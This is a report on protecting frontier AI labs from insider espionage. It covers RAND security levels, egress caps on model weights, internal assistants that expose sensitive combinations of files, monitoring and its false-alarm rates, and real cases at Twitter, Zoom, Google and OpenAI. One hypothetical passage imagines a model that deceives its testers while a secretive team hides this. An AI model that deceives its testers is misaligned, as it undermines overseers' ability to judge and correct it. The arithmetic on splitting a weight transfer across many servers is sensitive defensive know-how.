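| 5 | Top-priority operations by leading states | Weights not in public use sit on a completely isolated network; everyone works under supervision |

Limiting access by role appears at level 1, so RAND considers it basic hygiene. But a company with role limits can still be exposed to its own staff. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

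Level 3 covers insiders, but RAND's example is a disgruntled employee. A state-placed insider has an employee's access and may also have a government's hackers, money and technical advice. Level 4 or 5 is the more relevant standard for that kind of insider. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading labs at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, but this is one commentator's estimate and no published audit confirms it. The essay notes that Anthropic's cap on outgoing data resembles a level 4 measure, though Anthropic enforces its cap through the network and RAND's version uses hardware. This difference matters for insider threats because an administrator may be able to change a network setting from his desk.

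Some labs have promised more protection as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires additional security during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company never releases it. GPT-6 Astra has reached that level for cybersecurity, so the promise now applies. According to the essay, OpenAI's policy is vague about what the additional security would be, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has kept its promise.

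All five of RAND's security levels are for protecting model weights. Its 2024 study did not cover the security of training methods and source code, so an employee at a lab that had reached level 4 could still reveal an algorithmic secret in conversation.

### How long a stolen file takes to leave

An *egress limit* caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. At one byte (eight bits) per parameter, the weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters come to 8.4 trillion bits. Transferring them out would take a little over 23 hours at a cap of 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second, and about 97 days at 1 megabit a second.

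| Material | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1.05 terabytes | 23 hours | 97 days |
| 1,000 chatbot conversations, 12 megabytes | 1 second | 96 seconds |
| 2,000 pages of documents, 6 megabytes | half a second | 48 seconds |
| One account record, 1 kilobyte | under a thousandth of a second | under a hundredth of a second |

A 97-day delay gives a security team time to notice the theft, and an incomplete file is of little use to the thief. The delay also makes the stolen model less valuable. If open models trail the best closed ones by about six months in cyber abilities, the thief would lose more than half of that lead while waiting for the file.

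The cap is weaker than these figures suggest if the lab applies it to each server separately. At six bytes a word, 1 megabit a second carries about 20,000 words a second. If a chatbot writes 50 words a second for each user, one server under this cap could serve roughly 400 people at once. A popular service would need many servers. An insider who could send a different piece of the file through each of 1,000 servers could copy out the whole model in two hours and 20 minutes. A lab therefore has to monitor the total flow from all its servers, much of which is legitimate.

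This may partly explain why the experts RAND consulted disagreed so sharply about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and no great burden on legitimate users, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate use and wouldn't work. Both could be right about different systems, since a research cluster that sends out little data can have a tight cap but a public chatbot can't. No network cap stops someone from plugging in a storage drive, which is why there is a ban on devices at level 4.

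The cap is useless for small items at any practical setting. A lab would have to limit outbound data to less than a tenth of a bit per second to make a one-kilobyte account record take a day to leave. At that speed, a chatbot would need more than eight minutes to send a single word. The cap also can't stop a researcher from taking an idea they remember, since it never crosses the network.

### When an assistant can search everything

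Internal AI assistants make tiering difficult because they help an employee learn more from the material he can already open. Suppose a lab is negotiating with a foreign ministry. The chief executive's calendar shows a meeting with the ministry on Tuesday, a chat message mentions that the finance team needs a new price by Monday, and a planning document lists a possible data centre in the ministry's country. The lab may have left each of these open to all staff because none of them looks sensitive by itself. A junior employee who would once have needed luck or patience to find all three can now ask an assistant what the company is planning with the ministry and get the answer in a paragraph.

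Alfozan's alleged questions to Codex about OpenAI's Saudi meetings may be a real case of this. Prosecutors haven't said publicly where any answers came from. If Codex drew on files that Alfozan couldn't have opened himself, the assistant had too much access. If it drew only on files he could open, the tiers worked as designed, but OpenAI had left too much in the lower ones.

A lab can correct an assistant's excess access by making it search with the user's permissions. That wouldn't help in the ministry example, because the employee was entitled to read everything. The lab would have to reclassify the material, for instance by hiding the calendar entries and chats of anyone working on the negotiation. It would also have to find the sensitive combinations before an insider did. A security team could look for them by logging in to the assistant with a junior employee's permissions and asking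 about each confidential project.

Permissions are harder to apply if the lab has trained the assistant on internal documents instead of letting it search them. A search tool can check a user's permissions before it opens a file, but a trained model doesn't store what it learned in separate files that can be restricted, so it may reveal the contents of a secret document to any user. It is safest to train such an assistant only on material that all its users may see.

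Each of these fixes makes the assistant less useful. A new engineer benefits when it can find an old discussion in another team's chat, and most people who ask for such searches are just trying to do their work.

### The cost to research

The time researchers lose waiting for permission depends heavily on how fast approvers respond. In a lab with 1,000 researchers who each make two requests a week, losing half an hour to each request would add up to 1,000 hours a week, the equivalent of 25 full-time employees, while a three-minute wait would reduce the loss to 100 hours. A lab that wants tight access rules should therefore pay for enough approvers to keep waits short, or staff will start asking for broad permissions to avoid the queue.

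The productivity lost by separating teams is harder to measure. One team may spend a month on an approach that another has already abandoned, without either knowing. Among the measures for levels 4 and 5, RAND's experts disagreed most about the ones that would seriously affect productivity, collaboration and culture. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to something like the low tens, while others thought a cut of that size unnecessary, unrealistic or unjustified.

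RAND's answer to this dispute was software that lets researchers use a model without copying it, so a lab can limit direct access to a few people without stopping everyone else's work. This is a good answer for weights, but there is no equivalent for a training method, since a researcher can't improve a method without knowing what it is.

Stronger protection against theft can delay training. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share offering that it had delayed pre-training of a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). (Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training.) NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated report, adds that the safeguards were meant to protect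 intellectual property as well as weights. NDTV also calls this a pause in training, but according to both reports the filing disclosed a delay to pre-training, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic interrupted a run or started one late.

A month is a substantial delay in this industry, about a quarter of the average four-month lead that the best closed models held over the best open ones in early 2026. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. But the press accounts don't identify the new safeguards, so the delay can't be attributed to access tiering in particular. The filing lists both foreign states and insiders with access to the company's systems as possible threats, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Much of the work on safeguards may have been aimed at outside hackers.

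*Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that labs ask staff what working conditions they would accept before tightening the rules, and then design controls around the answers. This is kind, and it is also practical, because researchers who find the rules unbearable can leave for a competitor and take what they know with them.

### Secrecy and safety concerns

Access limits can also keep bad news from people who would act on it. Suppose a closed project team finds that its new model sometimes deceives the people testing it. Colleagues outside the team can't object to a release if they don't know about the problem. The team members know, but their shares may be worth more if the release goes ahead, and they may be fired for breaking the access rules if they tell a friend outside the project.

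Security staff could unintentionally make employees more reluctant to report dangerous experiments. According to Constantin, Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own employees. An employee who knows of a dangerous experiment may hesitate to report it if he thinks the office that monitors him will ask how he learned of it.

Defenders of tight access can reply that a lab can have a project checked without telling everyone about it. The lab can appoint safety reviewers with access to every project and let any employee report a concern to them, whatever tier the information belongs to. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would set up a programme to encourage internal "risk reporting", but it announced this alongside training on insider risk, so the programme may be more about suspicious colleagues than dangerous models. A lab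 could explicitly protect employees who report safety problems by stating in its access rules that telling a reviewer about one is never a breach.

The reply is persuasive as long as the reviewers are independent of the project's managers. But the arrangement creates a small group of people who can look into everything, and a foreign intelligence service would want to recruit one of them. For weights, the lab can reduce this risk by letting reviewers test a model without being able to copy it. However, a reviewer judging whether a training method is dangerous will usually need to understand the method, and could then leak it from memory.

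## Detecting an insider and responding

Some employees will be able to reach a lab's secrets however carefully it limits access, so it also needs a way to detect misuse. The known cases suggest that detection can take a long time.

### Five cases compared

The Twitter dates below come from Wu's complaint. The dates for Alfozan come from the complaint against him, as summarised by the US Department of Justice and in *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, a news report from the Israeli outlet Kikar HaShabbat. The charges against Alzabarah, Jin and Alfozan remain allegations.

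| Employee | Conduct began | First known response | Time between | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abouammo, Twitter | 12 December 2014 | FBI agents questioned him on 20 October 2018 | 3 years 10 months | A jury convicted him in August 2022 |
| Alzabarah, Twitter | 21 May 2015 | Twitter confronted him on 2 December 2015 | 195 days | He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day |
| Jin, Zoom | By May 2020 | Prosecutors charged him in December 2020 | About 7 months | Zoom fired him; he is not in US custody |
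| Ding, Google | 21 May 2022 | He was still on the staff in December 2023 | At least 18 months | A jury convicted him in January 2026; the judge later threw out the espionage counts |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | 17 August 2026 | OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September 2026 | 44 days | The FBI arrested him on 9 October |

The starting date for Alfozan is the day he allegedly first asked about OpenAI's meeting rooms. Staff found the recorder only about two days after it was put in place.

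Wu did not identify who first suspected Alzabarah. FBI agents were watching him within three hours of his leaving Twitter's building, so either the bureau already knew about him or it reacted very quickly to a call from the company. His managers probably knew nothing in early November, because he wrote in a note on the 5th that he had just reached the fifth of six engineering grades. Twitter was slow to cut its ties with Abouammo. In March 2016, three months after Twitter confronted Alzabarah, Abouammo was still asking its support staff to verify accounts for his "old partners in the Saudi Government".

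The table shows that an insider can keep operating at a large technology company for months or years. Five cases are too few for a meaningful average, though, and the table leaves out insiders who were never caught. Those insiders may have lasted longer than any of these five, or taken things that leave less evidence.

### How monitoring works

A monitoring system logs each time an employee opens protected material, recording when he opened it, where he connected from and the reason he gave. Software compares each entry with what his role requires, what colleagues in the same job do and what he did in earlier months. If something doesn't fit, an investigator looks for an innocent explanation, such as a customer's complaint or a temporary assignment.

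Several of these comparisons would have flagged Alzabarah's alleged lookups. His job gave him no reason to open individual accounts. Wu wrote that he had opened none between 24 February and 21 May 2015, but viewed the data of about 5,700 users in June alone. In July he was looking up users while in Saudi Arabia on approved leave.

An alarm based only on the number of lookups, with any sensible limit, would have missed him on 21 May, when he opened a single account, @mujtahidd. It would have caught him on 14 June, when he viewed about 5,500 accounts. An alarm for every lookup by an engineer with no support case to work on would have caught him on the first day, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

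Twitter could have compared his lookups with its records of requests for user data. On 29 May he looked up two accounts hours before Saudi police sent Twitter emergency requests for data on both. On 18 July he looked up three more, the day after Twitter granted requests about them. An engineer who doesn't handle such requests would rarely look up the same accounts by chance.

Alzabarah also looked at @mujtahidd on 27 and 28 September, as its owner was reporting that somebody had hacked it. Twitter agreed that the account appeared compromised. Wu stopped short of blaming him for the hack, but a check on which employees had recently opened the account would have shown his name two months before Twitter confronted him.

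These patterns are easier to see in hindsight. The FBI knew whose records to examine, but an analyst in 2015 would have had to find Alzabarah among all of Twitter's staff. Abouammo would have been even harder to find by counting the accounts each employee viewed, because he looked at only a few. If, as Wu wrote, his job gave him no legitimate reason to look at them, comparing his access with his job duties could still have flagged him.

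Monitoring also suits model weights because the file is so large that copying it out would not look like ordinary work. Suppose a researcher normally sends 5 gigabytes a day out of the lab's network. Copying a 1.05-terabyte model in one day would add 210 times that amount, an obvious jump. If he only doubled his usual traffic, the copy would take 210 days, even without an egress limit.

Monitoring fails to catch a researcher who steals information by remembering what his job requires him to read, because his log entries look like those of everyone else on his team. More detailed logging wouldn't change that.

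An insider planning to eavesdrop on meetings may leave traces while he prepares. According to Kikar HaShabbat, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI tool between 17 August and 16 September where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff, and what meetings a particular room had that day. Cameras recorded him near the executive conference room eight times in September. But an engineer looking for a free room might ask similar questions and walk down the same corridor, so the questions look suspicious mainly because of the recorder.

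### Why most alarms are false

When insiders are rare, even a good alarm flags mostly innocent people. A company might have 5,000 employees, five of them insiders, and an alarm that flags 80 percent of insiders and 1 percent of everyone else. On average, the alarm would flag four insiders and about 50 honest employees, so only about 7 percent of the people flagged would be insiders. The percentage is this low because honest employees outnumber insiders 999 to 1. It depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all employees who are insiders.

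A second alarm greatly improves the odds if it is independent of the first, meaning that an honest employee who trips one is no more likely than any other honest employee to trip the other. The table assumes that both alarms have the same error rates and that the company investigates only people who trip both.

| Alarms | Insiders flagged | Honest staff flagged | Share of those flagged who are insiders |
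|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Two, independent | 3.2 | 0.5 | 86% |
| Two, where half the honest staff who trip one also trip the other | 3.2 | 25 | 11% |

Several warning signs often have the same innocent cause. An engineer on a business trip abroad in the week before a product launch may log in at odd hours, from an unfamiliar location, and download far more than usual. A security team learns more by combining signs with different causes, such as an unexplained lookup and a colleague's report of an expensive gift.

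Requiring two signals also lets more insiders through. In the example, the company would miss almost two of its five insiders on average, compared with one under the single alarm. It can reduce the number it misses by responding to a first alarm with a quick check, such as looking for a matching support case, and saving interviews and searches for cases with more evidence.

False alarms also accumulate. If the company ran its single alarm every month, and each month's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 570 honest employees at least once in a year. The company therefore can't treat an alarm as grounds for punishing anyone.

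In the 2025 fiscal year, American defence contractors and universities with security clearances filed more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts, and a Pentagon agency identified about 2,900 incidents of foreigners seeking sensitive information or technology, or roughly one incident for every eight reports, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat as tech-theft strike force is* (2026). The ratio isn't a true success rate, because several reports may concern the same incident. The incidents are also approaches by outsiders, most of whom may never have recruited anyone.

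The error rates in the example are invented, and a lab would struggle to measure those of its own alarm. It would need to test the alarm on a good number of known insiders to see what share it catches. Martin and Mercer write that many established practices in personnel security have only limited evidence behind them, so a vendor who promises an 80 percent detection rate should have to explain where the number came from.

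### Confronting a suspect or waiting

Twitter confronted Alzabarah about his lookups before anyone was ready to arrest him. On 2 December 2015 it questioned him, put him on leave, took his work laptop and escorted him out of the building at about half past four. According to Wu's timeline, he phoned Almutairi, the alleged go-between, a minute later. That evening he and an associate both tried to reach the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles. Binasaker also spoke to the consul general, who called Alzabarah back just after midnight. At seven in the morning Alzabarah boarded a flight with his wife and daughter, and he emailed his resignation from the plane.

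The confrontation stopped the lookups at once. The FBI also got useful evidence from the laptop, including the messages in which he had told his wife why he was going to Washington. But the confrontation also warned him, and he acted on the warning.

Twitter was only partly to blame for his escape. FBI agents watched him that evening, and no one arrested him during his layover of more than six hours in Los Angeles the next day. The agents may not yet have had enough evidence to hold him. He had admitted looking at accounts out of curiosity, but that fell far short of proving that he worked for Saudi Arabia.

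After finding the recorder, OpenAI waited and put a camera in the conference room, which on 5 October filmed Alfozan coming in and apparently checking behind the television, according to Kikar HaShabbat. KQED's caption for an image from that day's footage makes the stronger claim that he was planting a device. Security staff also searched a bag he had left in another room and reportedly found a second, similar recorder in it, with his wallet and identity card.

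The company referred the case to the FBI, which arrested Alfozan four days after that visit. His lawyer at the time said the allegations didn't fit Alfozan's character and that he would study the evidence to learn what had happened and who was responsible. Hindustan Times reported that Alfozan later got bail on condition that he wear a GPS ankle monitor, keep a curfew and stay in northern California. Prosecutors are trying to return him to custody.

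OpenAI said it used its own AI to work out where the recorder came from and who planted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). That may be true, but OpenAI sells AI and has a commercial reason to credit it. A camera and an identity card would have made it much easier to identify the owner, even without AI.

The two outcomes are weak evidence for waiting, because the companies had different problems. A hidden recorder is itself evidence of a crime, while an employee's lookup may be only nosiness. Once OpenAI knew about a device, it could also stop holding sensitive meetings in that room, although the second recorder suggests it couldn't be sure the other rooms were safe. At Twitter, every extra day might have exposed another dissident, so the case for cutting off access immediately was stronger.

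A company can sometimes stop the losses without alerting the suspect, for example by removing a permission as part of a review of everyone's access and speaking to the FBI before speaking to him. This would have suited Alzabarah's case well, because he had no legitimate use for the permission and therefore little reason to object to losing it.

### Sweeps, training and counter-intelligence staff

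Physical searches can find devices that don't show up in access logs. The OpenAI recorder was a thumb-sized board with a microphone and a memory card, according to Combs, and it was plugged into the television, so it didn't need a battery. A radio-signal detector can miss a device that only saves sound to a card, so someone has to look behind the furniture. If a lab sweeps a room once a week, a device planted at a random time will be there for three and a half days on average before the next sweep. Daily sweeps would cut that to half a day. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's staff were doing a routine sweep or happened to look behind the television.

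Training helps most before an employee has taken anything. IANS, relaying a New York Times investigation, describes an engineer in Google's AI division whom a woman approached at a gym in New York. She said she was from a small town in California near his hometown, then suggested lunch close to where he was staying. The encounter "felt off" to him, so he reported it. Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper, but the public can't check how the team reached its conclusion.

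A report like his can protect secrets that monitoring can't, because it may end a recruitment before the employee has told anyone what he knows. A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected incidents of this kind had nearly doubled in a year. The estimate doesn't include the underlying count, so the rise could be from about 3 to 6 or from about 50 to 100. Some of the increase may come from staff reporting encounters they would once have ignored.

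Anthropic, OpenAI and Google issued staff advice in 2026, ranging from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies discussed no longer sending single men to conferences abroad, which would be unfair to the men and do little for security, since married people and women can be recruited too. Abouammo met Binasaker on an office tour that Abouammo had arranged as part of his job. Advice about hotel bars wouldn't have helped him, but a rule that staff report every gift and private meeting involving a foreign official might have.

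The labs are also hiring people who used to do this work for governments. Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, calls counter-intelligence recruitment a new phenomenon at frontier AI companies, according to *Help wanted* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, November 2026). Most of the salaries range from $200,000 to about $500,000. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic has put David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, on its national security advisory council. In an advertisement for a security engineer, the company calls itself "one of the most interesting targets in the world" for state-backed attackers.

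Experienced investigators know how intelligence services recruit people, and can tell a practised approach from a stranger's awkwardness better than software can. They also probably know whom to call at the FBI. But their authority inside the company may be limited, especially over the people with the most to reveal. "Security teams don't have a veto," the recruiter Kathy Lavinder told Reuters. A former security chief at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, guessed that 90 percent of companies completely ignore the possibility of a spy targeting an executive. That is only one man's impression, but it suggests a weakness in any system built mainly to watch junior staff.

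### Help from the US government

In February 2023 the US Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to keep advanced technology away from hostile states. It brought together the FBI, customs investigators and federal prosecutors in 12 metropolitan regions, according to MeriTalk's *Justice, Commerce Security Leaders to Head New Tech Strike Force*. Much of its work dealt with breaches of export law, but its tasks also included building partnerships with companies. By the end of 2024 it had brought 25 criminal cases.

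The Trump administration has since disbanded the strike force, according to six people cited by the New York Times. A White House official replied that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology. The reply, as IANS quotes it, doesn't address the strike force.

In October 2026 the attorney general created a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate cases against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse advanced AI. It includes the FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Its remit is broader than the old strike force's and covers civil lawsuits and comments on proposed laws, so it is unclear how much attention it will give to theft by employees. Nobody has published enough about its cases to judge whether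 it makes up for the loss.

A presidential memorandum from June 2026 may matter more for a lab trying to detect an insider. It directs federal agencies to help willing AI companies protect their technology, including with personnel vetting. The government may know that a friendly investor works for a foreign intelligence service, while the lab knows that one of its engineers has been opening files he doesn't need. Because these facts come from separate sources, one can serve as the independent second signal that the company in the example needed.

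But agencies guard this sort of knowledge closely, and may tell a company only that it should look into a particular employee. A lab that acts on an unexplained tip could ruin an innocent person's career, and the employee would have little chance to answer the accusation without knowing its source.

### Privacy and whistleblowers

Monitoring affects every employee, and almost all of them are innocent. The invented company logs the activity of 999 honest people for each insider. They have little reason to object to a record of who opened a customer's account, since the customer's privacy is also at stake, but much more reason to object if the company tracks their friendships, debts or messages home. It might well do so, because foreign recruiters are interested in the same things.

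A lab can answer much of this objection by monitoring access to its secrets instead of its employees' private lives. It can log access to weights, user conversations and restricted documents, tell staff exactly what it logs, and delete the records after a set period. Analysts can work with code numbers and learn a person's name only once a second signal justifies it. These limits would not have hidden Alzabarah, because his lookups were suspicious regardless of who made them. A lab that takes privacy seriously has to accept that they would make it harder to spot someone whose only warning signs are in his private life.

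The monitoring team needs watching as well. A foreign service that obtained the team's records would know which employees had which secrets and which of them were unhappy or under suspicion. The company could also misuse the records. ByteDance's staff obtained journalists' data to find out who was talking to the press. A lab could log its investigators' searches and have someone outside the security department review them.

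Whistleblowers are a harder problem, because an employee collecting evidence of wrongdoing can look much like a spy. Both may open documents outside their usual work, copy them late at night and contact people outside the company. If the security team treats this as espionage, staff will have another reason, besides strict access rules, to fear reporting a danger.

Campaigners for AI regulation have accused OpenAI of using legal pressure that could add to this fear. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. It demanded, among other things, his private messages with former OpenAI employees, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI hounds AI safety advocate over alleged link to Elon Musk*. OpenAI issued the subpoena as part of its lawsuit with Musk, not to monitor for spies. Still, an employee who heard about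 it might wonder whether his own messages to a campaigner would stay private.

Calvin had been campaigning for SB 53, a California law that he described as creating whistleblower protections at large AI companies. Legal protection against dismissal is useful, but it may come too late for someone the security team has already identified and questioned. A lab can reduce the risk by naming the regulators, lawyers and safety reviewers staff may contact, and excluding those contacts from its alarms. This exemption would be of little use to a spy, since a foreign government gains nothing from a report that goes only to an American regulator.

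The exemption doesn't cover the days before the report, when the whistleblower is still gathering documents. Instead of copying them himself, he could tell a safety reviewer where the evidence is and let the reviewer retrieve it. If he has already triggered an alarm, someone independent of both the security team and his managers should decide whether he is a suspect or a witness before anyone questions him.

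## Staffing rules based on location, legal reach and nationality

Monitoring can't catch a researcher who leaves with a method in his head, so some American officials and investors want labs to be choosier about who learns it. They usually talk about foreign staff, but "foreign" can refer to where people work, which government can compel them, what passport they hold or where their relatives live. Rules based on each of these would affect different people.

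### Four facts about an employee

*Legal reach* is a government's power to compel a person because of where they, their family or their property are. Imagine three engineers at one lab. Li is a Chinese citizen who works in Shanghai. Chen is also a Chinese citizen, but she works in San Francisco on a temporary visa and her whole family has emigrated. Miller was born in Ohio and works in the same office as Chen, but his wife's parents live in Shanghai. A ban on Chinese citizens would exclude Li and Chen but not Miller, even though Chinese police could put pressure on Miller's in-laws and Chen has no family in China for them to threaten.

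*Jurisdiction-aware staffing* means deciding what access each person may have, based partly on which governments have legal reach over them. The table applies these distinctions to the five best-known cases. The charges against Alzabarah, Jin and Alfozan are still allegations.

| Employee | Where he worked | Passport | Family | Foreign government with legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abouammo | San Francisco | US | No relatives reported in Saudi Arabia | None evident |
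| Alzabarah | San Francisco, and allegedly Saudi Arabia while on leave | Saudi | Wife and daughter in California | Saudi Arabia, at least during his leave |
| Jin | China | Presumably Chinese | Not reported | China, at all times |
| Ding | California | Chinese | Not reported | China, at least during his visits |
| Alfozan | San Francisco | Saudi, with US permanent residence | Wife and baby in the US until his arrest; extended family in Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia, through relatives and property |

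Alfozan has at least two Saudi bank accounts, according to the court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*.

A ban on access from China would have covered Jin the whole time and Ding only during his visits. A ban on access from Saudi Arabia would have blocked the look-ups that Alzabarah allegedly made while on leave there, about two months after he started.

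A ban on Chinese passport holders would have excluded Ding and presumably Jin. To exclude Alzabarah and Alfozan too, it would have had to cover citizens of Saudi Arabia, an American partner. The Trump administration gave the kingdom access to some of the most advanced US chips in 2025, according to Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post report. Even a ban on all foreigners would not have excluded Abouammo. A rule that treated permanent residents like citizens, as much American law does, would not have excluded Alfozan, and he might soon have become a citizen anyway. His lawyer said he had a naturalisation interview on 6 November, Khaleej Times reported.

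A rule about relatives abroad would have flagged Alfozan and probably Alzabarah, although prosecutors have not publicly alleged that anyone threatened either man's family. Legal reach best explains Jin's case, because he worked where the police could give him orders. It explains little about Abouammo, whom Binasaker won over with a watch and money.

These answers may overstate how much the rules would have helped, because a government that lost one recruit could have looked for another. Binasaker had contacts with both an American and a Saudi at Twitter, so excluding the Saudi would still have left him the American.

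### Zoom's limits on staff in China

Zoom had to deal with this problem early because it did much of its engineering in China, where it had more than 700 research and development staff in early 2020. The Chinese government blocked Zoom's service in September 2019. To restore it, Zoom agreed to appoint an in-house contact for Chinese law enforcement and to move the data of its users in China to a data centre there.

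In June 2020, after the Tiananmen meetings closed, Zoom said it would stop letting Chinese government requests affect anyone outside mainland China. That December, when prosecutors announced the charges against Jin, the company said it had tightened its internal controls and restricted China-based employees' access to its global production network, the live systems that carry customers' meetings.

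Restricting which files employees in China can open is a sensible use of a location rule. Police there can order an employee to open a file, but he can't comply if he has no means of opening it. The restriction also doesn't require anyone to judge his loyalty, and he can truthfully tell the police that he has no access.

However, the charges describe a way around limits on access. According to the Justice Department's announcement, Jin assigned a senior Zoom employee in the United States to end the meetings and close the accounts. The fabricated evidence gave that person a reason to act. Removing Jin's own access would therefore not have been enough unless American staff also checked what he sent them. The main evidence that Zoom's later limits worked is that no similar case has become public, which is weak evidence.

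### TikTok's American unit

TikTok attempted a much larger separation. In 2022 it created a subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, as part of a plan called Project Texas that it expected to cost about $1.5 billion. The US company Oracle would host American users' data, and the subsidiary's staff would control access to it. The plan would also have given the US government a say over the subsidiary's directors and hiring, but the government never accepted the plan as sufficient.

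The unit was meant to stop engineers in China from accessing American users' data. BuzzFeed News had documented in June 2022, from recordings of more than 80 internal meetings, that they did so repeatedly between September 2021 and January 2022. American colleagues sometimes had to ask them how the data flowed.

Later reports suggest data kept crossing the new boundary. In January 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that managers sometimes told American staff to share users' data with ByteDance colleagues outside official channels. That April a former employee told Fortune he had emailed spreadsheets of data on hundreds of thousands of American users to ByteDance staff in Beijing every two weeks during part of 2022. TikTok disputed Fortune's account. In a court filing that July, the Justice Department said employees had sent Americans' data through Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging system,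 and that some of it had ended up on servers in China.

Former employees may have grievances, and the Justice Department was defending a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see it banned, so neither is a neutral source. The strongest evidence comes from Ireland, though it concerns Europeans' data. TikTok had told the Irish regulator that it stored none of this data in China, then admitted in 2025 that it had found some there. The regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly for failing to show that the data staff in China could view remotely was adequately protected.

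In most of these accounts, someone with permission sent the data to a colleague abroad who needed it. Staffing a unit with Americans doesn't prevent this if they still work for managers whose projects depend on the office abroad.

On 22 January 2026 TikTok transferred responsibility for American users' data and the US version of its recommendation system to a new joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15 percent, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent. The venture has its own management, so its staff have better grounds to refuse a request from Beijing. But ByteDance kept control of advertising and online shopping, so staff at the two companies still have to work with each other. There is little public evidence yet on whether the two are staying separate in practice.

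A lab with a research team split between two countries would find it even harder than TikTok did to separate the two groups. TikTok could define what its American unit was supposed to keep, such as email addresses and viewing records, but nobody can list in advance the ideas that researchers will exchange when they work together.

### What Chinese law can require

Much of the concern about Chinese staff is based on article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. The article requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. It makes no exception for citizens abroad, and many American officials read it as a duty to spy on request.

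Others think this reading overstates the law. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, argued in 2018 that the law gave the state no power to make the company plant spying tools and didn't apply to its overseas subsidiaries. Jeremy Daum, a Yale specialist in Chinese law, has argued that the text is vaguer and less exceptional than its critics claim. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied to Huawei's lawyers that the wording matters little, because a company that refused the security services couldn't rely on a Chinese court to protect it.

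Clarke's point that real power matters more than the text of the law is the most useful one for staffing. It also counts against treating article 7 as a reason to exclude every Chinese citizen. If Clarke is right, a lab should ask what China could do to a particular person. An engineer in San Francisco with no relatives or property in China can ignore an order from Beijing if he stays out of the country, but an employee in Beijing can't, even if he is Canadian. China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, in December 2018 and held them for more than 1,000 days.

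Naturalisation changes the legal position more than the practical one. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese citizen who settles in America and becomes a US citizen loses his Chinese nationality under Chinese law. He is then no longer among the citizens article 7 addresses, but his parents in Wuhan may still be Chinese citizens.

Anthropic has applied a version of this argument to its customers. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies more than 50 percent owned by entities in China and other countries it considers adversarial. It reasoned that authoritarian governments can legally compel such firms to share data or assist intelligence agencies, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. An executive said the change could cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".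 At least one researcher has also left partly over Anthropic's statements about China. Shunyu Yao, who went to Google DeepMind, wrote that his disagreement with them made up about 40 percent of his reasons for leaving.

### American rules on data, exports and hiring

The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, depends mainly on where people live. It names six countries of concern: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It restricts employment agreements that would give certain people access to large collections of Americans' personal data, such as health data on more than 10,000 people. The restricted group includes foreigners who live mainly in one of those countries, and foreigners elsewhere who work for those governments or for companies they control. A Chinese citizen living in California counts as a US person under the rule.

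A chatbot company with millions of American users could easily pass the threshold, because people write to chatbots about their illnesses. The company could still give Li, in Shanghai, a job with access to this data, but only if it followed federal security requirements designed to keep people like him from seeing the data in usable form. The rule would have been relevant to Jin's job at Zoom had it existed in 2020, but it would not have affected the Saudi cases. It also doesn't cover trade secrets unrelated to individuals, so it doesn't limit who may learn a training method.

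Export law depends much more on nationality. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that under the *deemed-export* rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule exempts permanent residents. Some exceptions let companies share certain technology with nationals of partner countries, but none covers Chinese nationals. The employer must get a licence for each person before giving them access to the controlled work.

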